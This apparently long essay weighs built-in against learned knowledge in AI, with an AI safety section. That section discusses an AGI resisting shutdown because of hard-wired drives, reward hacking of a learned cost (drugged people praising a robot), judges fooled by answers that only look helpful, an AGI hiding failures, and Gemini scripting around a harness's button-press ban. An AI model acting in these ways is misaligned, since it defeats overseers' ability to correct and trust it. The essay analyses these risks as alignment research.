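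In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind introduced PLATO, a network that received a mask for each video frame marking which pixels belonged to which object, and that tracked each object over time. After training on 28 hours of simulated video, its prediction error was higher for impossible events than for possible ones in all five categories tested, including permanence and solidity. A similar network without separate representations of objects did much worse after training on the same videos, which is good evidence that object structure reduces the data needed for learning. But giving a system a separate record for every object already builds in a good part of object permanence.

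Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, reported in 2025 that V-JEPA learned about objects without built-in knowledge of them. V-JEPA is a transformer trained to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts learned features instead of pixels, so it can ignore details such as the flicker of leaves. It scored 98% on the IntPhys test, where guessing gives 50%, and did especially well on object permanence. Even a version trained on about a week of video beat chance. Networks that predicted pixels stayed close to chance, so what a network predicted mattered more than any built-in knowledge of objects.

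This weakens the claim that object permanence has to be innate, but less than the IntPhys score suggests. V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests, and it was close to chance on interactions such as collisions. In all such tests, an impossible video may contain an odd jump that a network can detect without any concept of an object. IntPhys reduces this risk by closely matching its possible and impossible scenes, but surprise at a vanished object still does not show that the network could use its expectation to find one, as the chicks did.

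Producing a correct video is a harder test than noticing a wrong one, and the best video generators of 2026 still make mistakes. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that objects in generated videos vanish behind screens and reappear in impossible places, or pass through solid barriers. The researchers wrote 150 programs that produce five-second animations of hiding, containment, falling and collision, and trained a model with 16 billion weights on 1.5 million of these clips, about 2,100 hours in total. Twenty people then compared its continuations of new clips with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each one.

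The specially trained model came first among the four that continue a video directly, and third overall. Its rating was 44 points below the two leaders, which means raters would prefer a leader's video to its own about 56% of the time. Training can therefore make a network competitive at object permanence without building it into the architecture, though the training clips contained a lot of human knowledge about objects. The ratings do not measure how often even the best model gets a hidden object right. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, so the result does not show that the model would track a hidden object in a kind of scene it was not trained on.

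## What the answer changes for AI safety

What an AGI starts with affects how well people can understand and control it. A programmer chooses the labels in a built-in map, but a network that learns from scratch forms its own internal concepts. Safety researchers have used this difference to argue about what goals an AGI would pursue, how suddenly it might arrive, and whether anyone could check it beforehand.

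### Goals that depend on learned concepts

Suppose a classical robot's map has a layer that marks beds. Its programmer knows where the program stores their locations, so she can write a line of code that makes the nearest bed the goal. An end-to-end agent may learn to recognise beds just as well, but its weights are random before training, so when its programmer writes the code, the agent has no representation of beds for such a line to refer to.

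Byrnes expects the same problem in an AGI that learns from scratch, with far more at stake. Its model of the world would be a huge store of unlabelled information, from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations. The designers might want it to cure Alzheimer's disease or act ethically, but the abstract concepts these goals involve are at best somewhere in the store, and early in training they may not exist at all. Byrnes considers this central to AGI safety because the worst accidents he foresees come from an AGI trying to do something its designers never intended.

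With a language model, a user can specify a goal by typing "find a treatment for Alzheimer's". A model that has learned English will connect the words to the right concepts without anyone locating those concepts in the network. But a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, so developers still have to train it to follow instructions, usually by rewarding answers that people or other programs judge to be good. If a judge cannot tell a helpful answer from one that only looks helpful, both earn the same reward.

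### What a genome can specify

A similar difficulty applies to evolution. A genome cannot attach a desire for many descendants to the concept of a descendant, because it wires the brain before the brain has formed that concept. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) extends this argument to most human values.

Turner starts with an AI that is supposed to value trees. Its designers would like to count the trees in its model of the world, but before training they cannot know which circuits will represent trees. He argues that a genome likewise cannot specify a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death, because that concept does not form in a predictable place in the brain. For the same reason, he doubts that genes directly specify reactions to thoughts about family, status or being cheated. Genes can specify reactions to sensory signals,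 which arrive in predictable places. For example, a genome could connect a simple face detector to cells in the retina and make its activity rewarding.

Turner doubts that concepts form in positions relative to one another that are predictable enough for genes to locate them. People blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain functions, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it, yet blind people care about others as sighted people do. He first put the chance that genes directly access several such concepts at about 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to fellow researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

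He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- evolution found a way to locate learned concepts, and AI designers could find one too;
- evolution found a way that designers cannot copy;
- genes cannot directly refer to most of the concepts people care about.

Turner favours the last option. He thinks that people develop their values indirectly, through simple inborn rewards and learning rules, and that designers might learn to instil values in an AI the same way.

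Commenters on Turner's essay proposed several ways around the obstacle. One pointed out that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so as it forms a concept of a dangerous stranger, it links that concept to the old fear circuits. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

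Another commenter suggested that a crude inborn detector can guide learning until a better concept replaces it. In imprinting, a chick's detector responds to any large moving thing that stays nearby, normally a parent, and the chick then learns what its parent looks like. The detector fails in unusual surroundings, as when Wood's chicks became attached to objects on a screen. Turner replied that imprinting relies on things the chick can see, so it does not show how genes could pick out a concept such as being cheated.

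A third proposal was to identify concepts by example. A genome could in effect store a few pictures of trees and, once the brain has developed, find the neurons that respond most strongly to them. The commenter offered this only as an illustration and doubted it would keep working for a superintelligent AI with very unfamiliar concepts. Turner accepted that such schemes are possible but expected most to fail in practice.

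The proposal most relevant to built-in structure is that people are born with a coarse model of the world that includes other people. Inborn rewards could then refer to this model, and learning would fill in the detail. Core knowledge of agents would be such a model. If infants have it, Turner's argument is weaker when applied to caring about people than to fearing death. A designer could similarly build a category for people into an AGI and use it to define some of the AGI's goals. The category would still have to keep referring to actual people as the AGI learned and its model of the world changed, which the proposal does not guarantee.

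I think the objections show that genes can influence learned values by more routes than Turner described, but every well-understood example uses a sensory cue that can mislead. Evolution can tolerate such failures because a species survives if most of its members turn out well enough. One commenter noted that some people do not care about others at all, and that designers of a powerful AI would want something more reliable.

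A reply in the same discussion, credited to the researcher Quintin Pope, gives a reason to find this variation somewhat encouraging. Picking the most altruistic of 1,024 random people takes only log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of selection, and that person is probably much kinder than the median. Modest changes to whatever produces altruism might therefore make a large difference. The commenter objected that this works because most people already care about others to some extent, and that among 1,024 minds drawn at random from all possible minds, even the most altruistic might not care about others at all.

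### LeCun's hard-wired cost

LeCun would build in very little knowledge, but he would build in drives. In the design he published in 2022, a trained world model predicts the results of possible actions, and the agent searches for actions with a low predicted cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost. In simplified form, the agent chooses actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

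IC(s₁) + IC(s₂) + … + IC(s_T) + V(s_T), where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here f is the learned world model, sₜ is the situation it predicts after action aₜ, IC is the intrinsic cost, and V is the critic's estimate of the costs that come after the last planned action.

Suppose a robot's intrinsic cost is 0.1 for each metre it travels and 10 for a collision. A clear 30-metre corridor costs 3. A 10-metre shortcut through a swinging door has an expected cost of 6, which is 1 for the distance plus 5 for a 50% chance of collision. The robot takes the corridor, although nobody gave it a route or told it about doors. The designer gave it a method of search and, as evolution did for Byrnes's hypothetical songbird, a standard for judging results.

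LeCun has kept to this approach. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun (2026) still proposes a modular agent that searches for actions within safety guardrails. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers world models crucial for safe action, since an agent with one can predict an action's effects before taking it.

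LeCun's 2022 proposal resembles Byrnes's account of the brain, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises as a learning system steered by a mostly hard-wired one. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes nevertheless disputes that the design would be safe. The proposal suggests hard-wired equivalents of pain and hunger, along with curiosity and a dislike of human suffering. Pain, hunger and curiosity could all give an AGI reasons to resist being switched off. Concern for people would have to outweigh those reasons, and it is much harder to specify than the other drives.

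No sensor can measure human suffering the way one can measure a low battery. LeCun's proposal covers this problem in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how LeCun would solve it. One way would be to have people rate videos of the robot's interactions, train a network to predict the ratings, and then freeze the network inside the cost module. The network would be reliable only for scenes like those in the videos, and an agent that searches widely for actions that the cost module scores well would tend to find scenes where the network is wrong, such as drugged people who keep praising the robot.

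The frozen network could instead take its input from the world model's learned concepts. But those concepts change as the agent learns, so the frozen network might gradually stop measuring what its designers intended. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift, but freezing the cost does not keep the meaning of its inputs fixed.

LeCun responds to such worries by saying that engineers make things safe through repeated refinement, as they did with jet engines. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by suggesting changes to LeCun's architecture. Refinement is a reasonable plan as long as engineers can notice and correct failures, but it is much less reassuring for an AGI that hides its failures or prevents people from changing it.

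The hard-wired part might be short even if it is difficult to get right. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of the wider theory Turner developed with Pope, guesses that describing a person's inborn reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, a designer could leave nearly all knowledge to learning but would still have to write a few thousand lines that nobody yet knows how to write.

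### A few insights or many separate skills

The amount of built-in content also mattered in a 2008 debate about how suddenly AI might overtake people. The economist Robin Hanson expected a capable mind to need many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. If minds have to be assembled this way, many developers will each contribute some parts and copy or buy others, so progress should be gradual and no single developer should get far ahead.

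Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected a few insights about the design of minds to matter most. A system built on them could acquire knowledge by itself and then improve its own design, so a small team might pull ahead of the rest of the world very quickly.

Byrnes's view of learning algorithms supports the idea that a few insights could be enough to build AGI. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) argues that these algorithms rest on simple principles, such as that patterns recur and things consist of smaller things. People can therefore write a learning algorithm by hand, even though they could never write out everything it learns. Byrnes also doubts that many mechanisms specialised for ancestral life could have enabled people to invent quantum mechanics. He says that researchers might understand the brain's learning algorithms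 within five years or might need a hundred, and he doesn't infer that AGI is close.

Current systems fit Yudkowsky's view of design better than Hanson's. Language models learned their common-sense knowledge from text rather than from staff who entered it by hand, and versions of the transformer also process images and play chess. But the concentrated advance Yudkowsky expected has not followed. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and competitors adopted it. Training the largest models takes so much data and computing power that a small team cannot overtake everyone else with a good idea alone.

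On the official version of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose rapidly during 2026, and the lead passed between Anthropic and OpenAI. One benchmark is a poor measure of overall progress, but these results combine the speed Yudkowsky expected with competition closer to what Hanson expected. Evidently, a design with little built-in content does not have to give one developer a lasting lead.

Both predictions depend on how hard it is to acquire knowledge. Hanson assumed that people would have to do much of the work, while Yudkowsky expected a good enough learner to do it with few resources. Today's models do the work themselves but need enormous resources. If someone built a system that learned as much as a person from as little experience, a small team could afford to train it, and the advance might be much more sudden. How many teams benefited would depend on how long the method stayed secret.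 The debate also concerned machines that redesign themselves, so evidence from systems that people designed cannot settle it.

### Inspecting supplied and learned parts

An engineer can test a built-in planner without the rest of the robot. She can give it a map, work out the shortest route independently, and compare the two. She can even prove that its method finds a shortest route on any map. To test a learned planner this way, she first has to find it inside the network and work out how the network represents places. For example, researchers had to train a second network to decode floor plans from blind navigation agents.

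Byrnes supports research on reading trained networks but gives four reasons not to rely on it for an AGI. Some learned skills may be hard to put into words, such as a charismatic salesperson's sense of what to say. There may also be millions of entries to examine, and at one hour each, a million would take 500 people a year of full-time work. An AGI that keeps learning would change during the inspection. Finally, a company that kept pausing its AGI to check it could lose to a less careful competitor.

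A designer can make an AI easier to inspect by assigning each part a job, even if the part's contents are learned. In LeCun's design, engineers would know which network predicts events and which estimates future costs, even if they could not interpret what either had learned. Byrnes considers this useful because engineers can then change how one part learns without searching for it. A commenter who disagreed with him warned that the labels could mislead, since training may put some planning or preferences into the part labelled the world model.

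A system can be unpredictable even when engineers can read one of its parts completely. In the trials in six homes, most of the modular robot's failures came from a wrong map, not from its planner. A proof that the planner finds the shortest route would not have prevented those failures. The researchers could, however, read the map afterwards and see what the robot had got wrong. Supplied parts may therefore be more useful for explaining failures than for ruling them out.

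Learned systems can also produce parts that people can read. The script that Gemini wrote to get round a ban on long sequences of button presses was ordinary code. But nobody had expected the model to write it, and inspecting the harness before the game would not have revealed it.

A built-in check on the system's actions avoids some of these difficulties. For example, a few lines of code could stop a robot from moving faster than walking pace within two metres of a person, whatever its trained network outputs. Engineers can test that rule thoroughly without understanding the network. In a real building, though, the rule depends on a trained detector to recognise people, so it will not slow the robot for someone the detector misses.

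## Learning experiments that could settle the question

The claim that a skill must be built in requires different evidence from the claim that building it in reduces how much experience a system needs.

### What successes and failures can prove

A single agent that learns to navigate from scratch would refute the claim that a navigation routine must be built in. Failed attempts cannot prove the claim, because a larger network or longer training might succeed. In simulated buildings, for example, trained agents navigated worse than classical ones until they had much more practice.

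Failed experiments also provide evidence. If researchers try 60 designs picked at random from some range and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the designs in that range would succeed. But a design outside the range may still work. Ruling out every learner would take a mathematical proof, and existing results, such as the bounds on how many examples a learner needs, cover only particular classes of learner.

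An agent's success shows that something is unnecessary only if the agent really lacked it. Those trained agents had no planner of their own, but a planner calculated their rewards during training, so their success does not show that a designer can do without one.

A built-in routine may reduce how much practice an agent needs, even if the agent could learn without it. To test this, researchers have to measure how much practice agents with and without the routine need to reach each of several skill levels.

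### Four agents in the same buildings

A suitable experiment would train four kinds of agent to reach given coordinates in simulated buildings. Two kinds would have a general bias, such as convolution, and two would have a network of similar size in which every unit can use the whole image. One kind in each pair would also have a built-in map and shortest-path planner. It would start by following the planner and could learn to overrule it, while the other would start with random moves.

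All four agents would use the same camera and depth sensor, practise for the same number of steps and have the same computing budget, including whatever the planner uses. Researchers would spend equal effort on tuning each design and repeat each run many times, since copies of one network can differ greatly by chance. The tests would use buildings that no agent had seen, because an agent can memorise the ones it trained in.

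An experiment that compares learners with and without a given bias can measure only what that bias adds to the learners' other biases. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* that even their standard transformer had inductive biases. It ignored the order of its inputs, and its last step forced each object to move as a rigid whole.

Suppose the agents needed the following amounts of practice to succeed in 90% of attempts. The figures are invented.

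| | No navigation routine | Navigation routine |
|---|---|---|
| No locality bias | 1,000 million steps | 200 million steps |
| Locality bias | 100 million steps | 50 million steps |

The routine cuts the practice needed to a fifth when the agent lacks the bias, but only to a half when the agent has it. If the two savings were independent, the agent with both would need 20 million steps instead of 50 million. Evidently, a learner with the right bias can learn part of what the routine provides with little practice. Researchers who tested the routine only on agents without the bias would overrate it, so the experiment needs all four combinations of bias and routine.

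If the routine saved nothing once the bias was present, the result would clearly favor those who want only general biases. If it saved as much with the bias as without, their opponents could say that the bias is no substitute for the routine. Either result would apply only to navigation. An AGI has to learn many other things, so the researchers should also give all four agents a task that involves no space, such as sorting cards by a hidden rule, to see whether the routine hinders learning.

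### Curves that cross and curves that do not

A single finishing line can mislead, because the better design may depend on how long the agents practise. Suppose x is experience in millions of steps and the share of failed attempts is

with the routine: 0.4x^(−0.1)

without the routine: 0.8x^(−0.2)

The routine halves the failures at the start, when x = 1, but the agent without it improves faster because its exponent is larger. The curves meet where 0.4x^(−0.1) = 0.8x^(−0.2), so x^0.1 = 2 and x = 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or about a billion steps. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the routine halved the failures without slowing improvement, so that both exponents were 0.2.

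| Millions of steps | Without the routine | With the routine, exponent 0.1 | With the routine, exponent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 32% | 25% | 16% |
| 1,024 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 16% | 6% |

When the curves cross, the routine reduces the experience an agent needs to reach low levels of skill but increases the experience it needs to reach high ones. To cut failures to 40%, the agent with the routine needs 1 million steps and the one without it needs 32 million. To cut them to 10%, the agent with the routine needs about a trillion steps and the one without it about 33 billion, so the 32-fold advantage has reversed. If both exponents are 0.2, the curves never meet, and the agent without the routine needs 32 times as much experience to reach any level of skill.

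Crossing curves would support Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps a system early and holds it back later. Even then, a robot that has to learn in the real world would be better off with the routine for its whole working life, because 1,024 million steps take about 32 years at one step per second. An agent that practises in a fast simulator could pass the crossing point in days.

Parallel learning curves would support the case for built-in routines, although an agent without one could still reach any level of skill with enough practice. The case would be stronger if the routine increased the learning curve's exponent, because the routine's advantage would then grow with experience.

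If the routine contains a mistake that the agent cannot overrule, the agent's failure curve should flatten. For example, if the failure rate with the routine is 0.1 + 0.3x^(−0.2), it again starts at 40% but never falls below 10%, and the agent without the routine overtakes the one with it at 3,125 million steps. If the curve does flatten, designers should correct the routine or let the agent overrule it, but they may not need to remove it.

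Researchers have measured how error falls with more training data in networks with different general biases, and the results conflict. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that better network designs lowered the error but did not change the curve's exponent, which determines how quickly error falls as data grows. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.75 as they built more symmetry into networks that predict forces between atoms. With ten times the data, error falls by a factor of about 2 in the least symmetric network and about 5.6 in the most symmetric.

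How researchers add a bias also matters. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh encouraged symmetry through a training penalty instead, each training step took six times the computation, and the exponent for computing power stayed the same. A navigation experiment should therefore not treat one way of supplying a map as a test of all of them.

The results of Brehmer and colleagues show how hard it is to predict a crossing. Their symmetric network had about half the error of the standard one at every computing budget up to 10¹⁹ operations. The best estimates of the exponents, 0.236 for the symmetric network and 0.268 for the standard one, imply that the curves would cross at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. But the margins of error overlap, so the curves may be parallel and never cross. In the navigation example, changing the gap between the exponents from 0.10 to 0.08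 moves the crossing from 1 billion steps to nearly 6 billion. Researchers would have to train the agents up to the crossing point, or close to it, to be confident that it exists.

### Worlds that break the routine

Another kind of experiment changes the world so that the routine's assumptions are false. A grid map assumes flat space. If a robot walks three 5-metre legs, turning right between them, the map puts it 5 metres from its starting point. On a suitably curved surface, the same walk brings it back to the start. A simulator can create such a surface, or connect distant corridors with invisible "wormholes".

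One-way teleports break a different assumption, that the way back is as long as the way there. A door might lead from the kitchen to the attic, while the attic's only door leads to the cellar. A grid cannot represent this, but a graph can, because it lists the places and where each door leads. A shortest-path search works equally well on either, so researchers should include an agent with a planner and a graph. If only the agent with the grid fails, the problem is the format of the map, not the planning.

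Supporters of general biases should expect an agent without a built-in routine to learn a world with teleports about as fast as an equally complex ordinary world. They should also expect an agent with a built-in grid planner to learn the teleport world more slowly than the agent without one. Supporters of built-in routines can accept both predictions and reply that no useful robot will ever work in a world with teleports, so the fair test is how much learning the routine saves in ordinary buildings. Experiments in altered worlds are therefore better for finding out what an agent assumes than for judging whether the assumption is useful.

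An agent trained from scratch in ordinary buildings may learn to assume flat space too. Researchers should start some agents in the altered world and move others there after they have practiced in ordinary buildings. If agents without a built-in routine do badly only after such a move, they have learned the assumption, but if they do badly even when they start in the altered world, the assumption is somewhere in their design.

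Even ordinary mazes break the assumption that walking distance equals straight-line distance, because walls force detours. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes agents in a U-shaped corridor that learned to estimate their distance from a goal. Some represented distances in ordinary flat geometry and others in hyperbolic geometry, which suits branching paths. The flat versions tended to steer the agent at the wall between it and the goal, while the hyperbolic ones did not. A flat network can also learn the maze's branching structure but may have to be much deeper. Hyperbolic geometry contains no route or search procedure, yet it gave the agent some of the help in avoiding the wall that one might expect from a planner.

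Psychologists have already put people in impossible spaces. In a 2017 experiment by William Warren and colleagues, people walked through a virtual maze with two wormholes that moved them to another part of the maze and rotated the maze by 90 degrees. According to *Metric information in cognitive maps*, only one of fifty people noticed anything odd. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* (Muryy and Glennerster, 2021) found that people could usually take the shortest route between remembered objects, even in impossible mazes. An earlier study, however, had found that people pointed in badly wrong directions in such mazes.

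People seem to find routes using something like a graph, but point to objects using flat geometry. This fits experiments recounted in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026), in which people who explored curved spaces often pointed to objects as if the space were flat, even when they knew it was curved. But some researchers object that people may stretch and cut a flat mental map to fit a maze with wormholes, so good route-finding does not prove that they use a graph.

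These experiments can't show whether the flat assumption is inborn, because every participant had already spent years in flat surroundings. Researchers can control a machine's experience from the first step, as Pak and colleagues did in their virtual chick chamber.

### Taking familiar cues away from people

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a game by changing the game so that the knowledge no longer applied. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout, reward and shortest solution. A new group of 120 people played each version, and they were told how to move but not what the goal was.

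| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Textured background that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
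| All of these visual cues hidden | about 20 minutes | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone picked up the key before going to the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding which things were objects slowed players more than hiding what the objects were. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations (for example, that distinct things are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike) matter more than specific facts about keys and spikes.

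To check whether changing the pictures had simply made the game harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. The agent needed about as much practice as on the unaltered version when they hid the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or what could be climbed. It needed nearly twice as much when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to its convolutional network. The experiment thus showed that the agent had one of the general biases that people relied on. However, the averages cover only five successful training runs and leave out any that failed.

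Like the Frostbite results, these do not show which of the players' expectations are inborn, although Dubey and colleagues note that the most useful ones are also the ones infants show earliest.

Visual knowledge also explains only part of the gap between people and machines. In a simpler game from the same study, players made about 3,000 moves a minute, and the agent needed about 4 million moves to solve it. People who could not use any of the visual cues still finished the harder game in 20 minutes, or about 60,000 moves at that rate. That is less than a sixtieth of the practice the agent needed for the easier game. These people still knew how gravity and the arrow keys work, and they may also have been better learners. The difference may be smaller than this, because many people gave up on the hardest version.

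The same study includes a game in which prior knowledge hurts performance. Thirty people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. This ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

An experiment on machines could run this procedure in reverse. Researchers would give agents one expectation at a time, such as an interest in distinct objects, and measure how much less practice they need. Unlike the human experiment, this would show how much each expectation helps a learner that starts with nothing else.

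### What a trained network assumes

An agent without a built-in routine may learn to navigate and still have no general idea of space. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, the inductive-bias probe, which examines how a trained network generalises when it learns a new task from very few examples.

Take a corridor with five positions. A network reads a list of moves, such as "right, right, left" or "right, stay". Both lists lead from position 1 to position 2. To find out whether the network treats them as the same place, Vafa and colleagues proceed as follows:

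1. They train the network to predict the next move in many such lists.
2. They give each position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and make a set of 100 examples, each consisting of a list of moves and the label of the place where it ends.
3. They train a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers for new lists.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and a new copy each time.

They then calculate two scores. If m(x) is a copy's answer for the list x, the scores are

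respecting places = P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in the same place)

distinguishing places = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ end in different places)

Both scores are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 would respect places perfectly without distinguishing any of them. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 means perfect. They also tested networks on Othello, a board game in which different orders of moves can lead to the same board. The networks labeled "untrained" in the table skipped the first step.

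| Network | Corridor: respects | Corridor: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained networks' top prediction was a legal move every time in the corridor and about 90% of the time in Othello. Yet in Othello, training made the transformer no better at treating equivalent positions alike and worse at telling different ones apart. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping is enough to predict legal moves but not to answer a new question, such as which player has more pieces.

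The LSTM did much better than the transformer in the corridor. It is recurrent, so it processes the moves in order, which suits a world where each position depends on the one before. This general bias helped the network learn about places without a built-in map or planner.

In their largest experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted future positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, the formula that best described its answers was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A simple program given the planets' true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law of gravity from the same kind of test.

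The probe would be useful to add to the experiment with four agents. An agent without a routine might match the others in ordinary buildings by using many local tricks, and the probe could reveal this before the agent failed somewhere unusual. The probe's main limitation is that researchers must specify what the network should have learned. A low score shows that the network does not generalise by place, but not what it does instead.

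### What spoils such tests

Designers often supply or withhold knowledge without noticing. In the orbit experiment, for example, Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions were at first as unrelated as distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that this choice contributed to the failure. Computing gravity requires accurate distances, and the network's representation of space was distorted even after training.

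Liu and colleagues changed the setup by giving the network ordinary coordinates, adding noise during training so that it learned to correct small errors, and limiting its input to the two latest positions. They could then read the force almost exactly from the network's internal activity. With 100 positions, the network learned the shape of each ellipse instead, and it predicted orbits more accurately than with two.

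Liu and colleagues' result supports the view that general biases can be enough, but less strongly than it seems. In Newton's mechanics, predicting the next position takes exactly two successive positions, so the choice of two already builds in a fact about physics. They also used a simpler set of orbits and read the force from the network's activity. That doesn't show whether the network would use the force on a new task, which the inductive-bias probe would test.

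In navigation experiments, hidden help usually comes from a position sensor or a reward based on the shortest route. Researchers should list everything the agent or its training receives from calculations on the true map, then repeat the experiment without it. An agent rewarded only on arrival will learn much more slowly, and the extra practice it needs is part of the measure of how much the route calculations had helped.

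Pretraining causes a different problem because language models have probably learned shortest-path search from human writing. Their success or failure in a maze is therefore weak evidence about an untrained learner. To test whether a routine must be built in, researchers have to start from random weights or know exactly what the earlier training contained. New worlds with unusual rules help, but a model that has read about graphs can apply that knowledge even to a maze with teleports.

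An agent may also write a routine for itself, as Astra did when it wrote a program to get through a maze. The experiment can still test whether the routine must be built in, as long as the agent did not learn the method from people. But the learning curves become harder to interpret, because from then on the experiment compares two agents with planners. Researchers should save any program the agent writes, note when it first appears, and run a second group that cannot execute code. If an agent that had never seen human writing produced a working planner, that would be the best evidence yet that designers can leave routines out.

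The table lists the main possible results, assuming that the researchers have dealt with these problems.

| Result | Position it would favour |
|---|---|
| An agent without the routine learns to navigate unseen buildings | General biases, since this routine is not necessary |
| Every agent without the routine fails at every budget tested | Built-in routines in practice, though necessity remains unproven |
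| The routine saves nothing once the agent has the general bias | General biases |
| The learning curves stay parallel, with the routine ahead | Built-in routines wherever practice is costly |
| The curves cross | Routines for agents with little practice, general biases for those with a great deal |
| The routine helps in ordinary buildings but does lasting harm in altered ones | Routines that the agent can learn to overrule |
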